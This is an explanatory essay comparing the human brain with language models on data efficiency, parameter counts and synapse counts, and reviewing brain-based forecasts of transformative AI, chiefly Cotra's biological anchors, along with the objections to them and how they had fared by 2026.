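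Hinton made much the same point in 2026. He said a person lives for 2 or 3 billion seconds and has 100 trillion connections, or 30,000 to 50,000 connections for every second of life, while a language model has few connections and thousands of times more experience. In The Singju Post's transcript, he calls backpropagation very good at "packing huge amounts of knowledge into not many connections", but says people have a different problem, which is to extract as much as they can from each experience. He gave this as one reason to think the brain might not use backpropagation at all.

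That is a better argument than the one from 2023. It keeps the claim that backpropagation is better at compression but drops the suggestion that the model is the better learner overall.

### Whether people really learn from less

The figures above count only words, but people also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Hinton has estimated that a person makes 5 to 10 billion eye fixations in a lifetime, each a brief pause of the gaze on one spot. AI systems typically turn an image into a few hundred or a thousand tokens. If every fixation counted as a new image, a person would see trillions of tokens in a lifetime, and the person's advantage would mostly disappear.

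Gwern rejects this explanation because much of the input is repetitive. Someone who spends an afternoon at a desk sees nearly the same picture thousands of times. Gwern adds that blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems), which would be surprising if raw sensory input mattered so much. These are good reasons not to count every fixation in full, but they don't establish how large the discount should be.

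Another possibility is that children get more from each experience because they choose what to learn. Gwern doubts that too, since children will happily watch the same video hundreds of times. As a child, he spent weeks running Mario into the first pit because he found the sound effect funny.

Hinton has challenged the idea that people need fewer examples than AI models to learn. On a 2023 panel at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, he said that earlier comparisons had been unfair because they set an MIT undergraduate, who already knows a great deal, against a network that starts from nothing. If you give a new task to the undergraduate and to a trained language model, he said, the difference in how many examples they need is much smaller. Both have what statisticians call a rich prior, meaning they already know so much about the world that a few examples are enough. Learning this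 way is known as few-shot learning.

Gwern lists similar studies in which researchers trained models on about as much text as a child encounters, asked models to translate an unfamiliar language using a single grammar book, and compared artificial vision systems with chicks raised in virtual reality. He writes that in these narrow comparisons, networks look roughly as good as people or animals at learning from small amounts of data.

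But a language model usually picks up a new task from examples in its prompt, without changing any of its parameters. Few-shot learning therefore tests how well the model uses its prior knowledge, whereas the person's advantage is in acquiring such knowledge from far fewer words. The undergraduate needed about 20 years and at most a billion or so words, plus whatever evolution had built in, while the model needed 10 trillion tokens. Hinton is right that AI doesn't always need huge amounts of data to learn something new, but this doesn't show that training is efficient.

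### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton also attributes the model's knowledge to sharing between copies of a network, which is separate from how much it learns from each word. Developers can run many copies of one network, give each a different part of the data, and average the changes to their weights, so that every copy gains from the data given to the others. This works because the copies are identical, so a given weight has the same function in each. Brains are wired differently from one another, so one person's synapse strengths would be useless in another person's brain. Hinton says in Brown's report that he has to go through "a long, painful process" of explaining to pass on what he knows about quantum mechanics.

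According to the abstract of Hinton's 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* for the University of Bristol, digital networks share information millions of times more efficiently than people do, which is one reason large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

Pooling gives models an advantage that people lack, mainly by letting a model get through far more text than any individual could. This supports the explanation that models know more because they have more experience. A network with a mediocre learning algorithm could still know more than anyone alive if enough copies of it processed the text.

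### The same figure in 2022

In a conversation in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), Hinton used the brain's 100 trillion synapses to explain how a learner can manage with little data. A year later, he began using them to suggest that brains learn less well than AI.

Hinton treated each eye fixation as one training example. With 10 billion fixations and 100 trillion synapses, the brain has 10,000 synapses per example. With 5 billion fixations it would have 20,000, and he allowed for as many as 100,000. Statisticians traditionally advise giving a model fewer parameters than training examples, because a model with too many can memorise its examples without learning anything general.

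Hinton tried the brain's ratio on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. At 10,000 parameters per image, the network would need 600 million parameters. He used about half a billion, or roughly 8,300 per image, and it worked. A language model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens has a tenth of a parameter per token, so the digit network had about 80,000 times as many parameters per example.

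His explanation was that such a large network very quickly gets every training image right. It then has no errors to correct, so it stops learning before training does it much harm. He admitted that part of this remains puzzling, because a network of that size could memorise the images even with randomly assigned labels, yet when the labels are real it finds the pattern in them.

Recognising digits is an easy task, and the experiment shows only that a huge surplus of parameters does not prevent learning. It doesn't show that the surplus helps, or that a smaller network would have needed more images. But it still undermines the inference Hinton drew a year later. A learner with 10,000 connections to spare for every example doesn't need to store knowledge compactly, so we should expect it to store little knowledge per connection, whether its algorithm is good or bad.

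### Gwern's proposal that spare synapses help people generalise

Gwern suggests that the surplus is why people learn so much from so little data. On his account, today's language models are small for the amount of data they get and absorb an enormous number of facts and shallow patterns, while the brain is enormous for the amount of data it gets and makes large, rough adjustments as it learns. The brain performs badly for years and memorises little, but eventually finds a solution that captures the real structure of the problem and works in unfamiliar cases. He calls this jump "catapulting".

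The idea builds on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after a long stretch with no visible progress, starts getting new ones right. It would also explain why people forget most of what they experience, why childhood is so long, and why language models that know so much still make mistakes no person would make. If Gwern is right, we know less than a chatbot, as Hinton observed, because our brains give up some knowledge to generalise better.

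Gwern proposes testing this directly by training a model of several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, with unusually large adjustments that rise and fall in cycles, and then measuring how well it does arithmetic, classifies small images, and handles examples designed to fool it. Models that large now exist, but their developers train them in the ordinary way, on as much data as they can get. Gwern first published the essay in April 2024 and last revised it in June 2026. He gives the idea his highest score for importance but rates it "unlikely" to be right.

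## Forecasting AI from the size of the brain

A forecaster can turn a brain comparison into a date by picking a quantity for the brain, converting it into a quantity for AI models, and extending the trend in that quantity to the year when models catch up. The simplest version appeared in a 2023 TIME profile of Hinton. The magazine reported that companies were enlarging their models so fast that AI systems could have 100 trillion connections, roughly as many as the brain, in less than five years.

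This predicts only a model's size. It can be used to predict ability only if a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would also think roughly as well as a person.

### Extending the trend in parameters

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. A model with 100 trillion would be about 570 times as large, or nine doublings away. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, reports that the first GPT had 117 million parameters, that GPT-3 came two years later, and that GPT-4 followed less than three years after that, in 2023, with about 1.8 trillion. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the count doubled roughly every ten months. GPT-4 was still almost six doublings short of 100 trillion. At that pace, a model would have reached 100 trillion around the end of 2027, so TIME's arithmetic was sound.

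Then the leading models shrank. Erdil estimated from the speed and price at which companies served them that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Models have since grown again, but Kimi K3, which came out more than three years after GPT-4, has 2.8 trillion parameters, only 1.6 times as many as GPT-4.

At that rate, parameter counts double every five years and reach 100 trillion in the 2050s, but the date depends almost entirely on which models the forecaster counts. If the unsourced estimate of nearly 8 trillion parameters for Claude Mythos 5 is right, counts double about every year and a half and reach 100 trillion around 2032. The consultancy Omdia puts growth since 2021 at only about 5% a year, according to BizTechReports (2026). Starting from Kimi K3, 5% growth would take more than 70 years to reach 100 trillion.

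The number of parameters each synapse counts as also matters more when AI models grow slowly. Counting each synapse as six parameters, the lowest figure from the single-neuron studies, adds two years to the forecast at the 2020 to 2023 pace, but 13 years at Kimi K3's pace.

### Why training compute predicts better

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is roughly proportional to the model's active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. To find the best split, researchers train many models and fit formulas called scaling laws to the results. Erdil explains that the first influential scaling law, from 2020, favoured large models. The "Chinchilla" scaling law replaced it in 2022. Its best split uses far more text per parameter,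 so developers began training smaller models for longer.

The popularity of ChatGPT gave companies another reason to keep their models small. A company trains a model once but pays to run it every time somebody uses it, so it can save money by training a small model on even more text than the Chinchilla law recommends. Companies also use large models to train small ones, a technique called distillation. Erdil estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would cost $3,000 per million tokens on 2024 hardware and generate 10 to 20 tokens a second. That comes to roughly $160 for an hour of continuous writing, a price at which a customer could hire a person instead.

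Ranking AI models by parameter count can put them in the wrong order. By the end of 2024, Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the original GPT-4 on benchmarks overall with about a twenty-sixth as many parameters.

Training compute is a better guide, though not a perfect one. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train (21 followed by 24 zeros) and Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵. Llama 3.1 has less than a quarter of GPT-4's parameters but took nearly twice as much compute to train. The Decoder reports that soon after GPT-4's release, Altman compared the race for parameters to the old race for faster processor clock speeds, which turned out to be a dead end.

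### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast based on the brain came out three years before TIME's and predicts training compute. Cotra (2020) wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She asked how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI" (TAI), a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when somebody could afford that compute.

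Cotra's main method starts from the brain's operations per second. She relies on a report by Joseph Carlsmith, who puts the number of synapses at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, each passing a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second. If one signal counts as one operation, 1,000 trillion synapses passing one signal a second perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is Cotra's central estimate. The estimate therefore still depends on the synapse count, and also on an assumption about how many operations a synapse performs each second.

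Cotra then assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as many operations as the brain, or 10¹⁶ a second, because the AI designs of 2020 were probably less efficient. A typical network performs 1 to 100 operations per parameter for each input, and a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, so it could have anywhere from 10 trillion to 100,000 trillion parameters. She settles on one parameter for every 30 or so operations a second, which gives about 300 trillion parameters, three times the conventional synapse count.

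A bigger model needs more training data. Cotra's formula is:

training compute = operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

The number of data points is about 1,700 times the 0.8 power of the parameter count. For 300 trillion parameters, this comes to 650 trillion data points, or about two per parameter. The seconds are "subjective", meaning that each is the time a model needs to take in as much as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of text.

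Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was the seconds per data point, which she calls the effective horizon length. This is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. When a model predicts the next word, feedback is immediate. When it learns an unfamiliar job, feedback might take months. In evolution, which gave people their ability to learn, feedback came about once a generation. But developers may be able to get feedback sooner by having people rate each step or by breaking long tasks into short ones.

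With a horizon of one year, or 32 million seconds, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁸ operations. Cotra used ranges instead of single values, and her medians are somewhat lower. She also considered three other ways of using biology, and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be right.

| Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (operations) | Weight |
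|---|---:|---:|
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of months to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% |

For the genome estimate, she kept the brain's operations per second but gave the model only 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in human DNA. For the evolution estimate, she assumed 10²¹ animals, each with the nervous system of a tiny worm, and added up their neural computation over the billion or so years since neurons appeared.

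The lifetime estimate is the simplest. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second performs 10²⁴ in 32 years. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold because AI models already needed far more experience than people, then raised it further because companies would already have built transformative AI if it took so little computation. She was right to raise it, since GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as a brain performs in 32 years, on the estimates above, and did not transform the economy as the Industrial Revolution did.

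Cotra extended three trends, which Epoch AI summarises, to turn her compute estimates into a date. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years, and the price of compute to halve every two and a half years. She also expected spending on the largest training runs to double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the biggest economy's output. Together, these projections gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

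### Objections to using the brain as a target

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar forecast. He estimated from studies of the retina that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second, and predicted human-level AI around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this failure to attack the whole approach. He argues, in an imaginary conversation with Moravec, that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how fast people learn to build AI, and how much computing power they need at each stage of that knowledge. Moravec could graph the first, but he knew almost nothing about the other two.

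Yudkowsky is also confident that a well-designed mind would need fewer operations than a brain. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things in parallel that a computer could do one after another, often with less total work. He also cites the fact that synapses are noisy. If he is right, a model doesn't have to match the brain's resources. The failure of Moravec's predicted date shows that matching them isn't enough.

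Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argues in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's forecast doesn't depend on today's methods succeeding. He quotes her argument that once people can afford to build transformative AI by an expensive route, somebody will plausibly have built it by that route or a cheaper one. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes 2050 closer to a latest likely date than a best guess. Karnofsky comes close to accepting this in *Forecasting transformative AI*, where he thinks the method is more likely to give a date that is too late than too early.

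Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, make the opposite objection, that Cotra's figure is too low. They put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times her figure. If the brain's synapses carry 10¹⁵ signals a second, each signal would have to account for 100,000 to a million operations. The single-neuron studies give some reason to doubt this, because better-designed networks needed far fewer parameters to copy a neuron.

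Their forecast depends only partly on the brain estimate. They put the chance that AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043 at 0.4%, which they calculate by multiplying ten probabilities, including 60% for cheap, capable robots and 70% for avoiding a war that derails progress. The brain estimate mainly affects two of the ten, a 16% chance that running such an AI costs under $25 an hour and a 46% chance that industry can build enough chips and power plants. If both were certain, the total would still be only about 5%. They also point out that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number.

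### How Cotra's forecast had fared by 2026

According to the blogger Scott Alexander, most forecasters now expect human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), he concludes that Cotra's reasoning was largely right but her date was about twenty years too late. As she expected, AI improved mainly because companies built more computing power, and better algorithms acted like a multiplier on that power. The product of the two is called effective compute.

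Cotra's numbers implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, according to a 2025 review by John Crox that Alexander draws on. Her forecasts for spending and chip prices were close. Most of the error came from her forecast for algorithms, which became three times as efficient each year instead of 1.3 times.

GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train, and Cotra's middle estimate for a brain-sized network is 300 billion times that. Starting in 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would cover the difference by 2041, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would cover it by 2031. Cotra's own date was later because she expected some of the trends to slow. When Crox put the corrected rates into an updated version of Cotra's model, the result was 2030.

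Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. The real halving time was under eight months. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 program was an easy task. Cotra had warned readers that she had studied algorithmic progress less than any other part of the model.

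Alexander adds that the stranger anchors hardly affected the result. The highest and lowest cancel out, and keeping only the middle estimate for a brain-sized network gives nearly the same date. But this doesn't make the middle estimate any better. Averaging helps when several people measure the same thing with random errors, whereas these estimates come from incompatible theories of what training has to reproduce. The evolution estimate, for example, mostly counts computation inside worms, which has little to do with how efficiently engineers can search for a good design.

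In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relates an objection from one of his readers, David Schneider-Joseph, to Cotra's allowance for AI being less efficient than the brain. Cotra had drawn on comparisons between inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Schneider-Joseph notes that most of these comparisons would have come out about the same twenty years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the AI of 2020. He quotes her as putting AI designs about 300 times behind the brain, whereas her estimate of model size allows for only a factor of 10, but the objection applies to either figure. At the rate algorithms have actually improved, they gain a factor of 300 in a little over five years.

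Yudkowsky had expected some new approach to make such calculations obsolete. The nearest candidate so far is reasoning, in which a model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first such models in September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Neither TIME nor Cotra allowed for reasoning, because the extra computation happens when somebody uses the model.

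Alexander doesn't think reasoning is a big enough change to count as the shift Yudkowsky had in mind. Users pay for the extra steps every time, while a company pays for training once, which supports his view. But because of reasoning, two copies of a model with identical parameters can differ in ability if one has more time to think. And Yudkowsky's broader expectation, that AI would arrive well before 2050 by one route or another, looks more accurate in 2026 than Cotra's median.

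### A model of known size in late 2026

Kimi K3's parameter count is public, so it can be compared with these forecasts. Kimi K3 has about 3 trillion parameters, which is about three times the 1 trillion synapses that Cotra estimates for a mouse and about a hundredth of the 300 trillion parameters in her central estimate for transformative AI.

The gap in computation is wider. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, or about 200 billion for Kimi K3. At a human reading speed of about five tokens a second, Kimi K3 would perform 10¹² operations a second, which is a thousandth of Cotra's figure for the brain and a ten-thousandth of what she thought a transformative model would need.

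In 2020 Cotra wrote that her framework implied the models of that time should be less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees. Mice are still much better than Kimi K3 at escaping predators. But by late 2026 the best AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the leading open models are only some months behind. This shows that a model can do a lot of useful work at a small fraction of the brain's size. It doesn't contradict Cotra's estimate, which was for a model that transforms the whole economy, built with the algorithms of 2020.

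Outsiders can't make the same comparison for the strongest models because their developers keep the sizes secret. If one of those models turns out to be transformative, people outside the company may not know whether it had 3 trillion parameters or 100 trillion.
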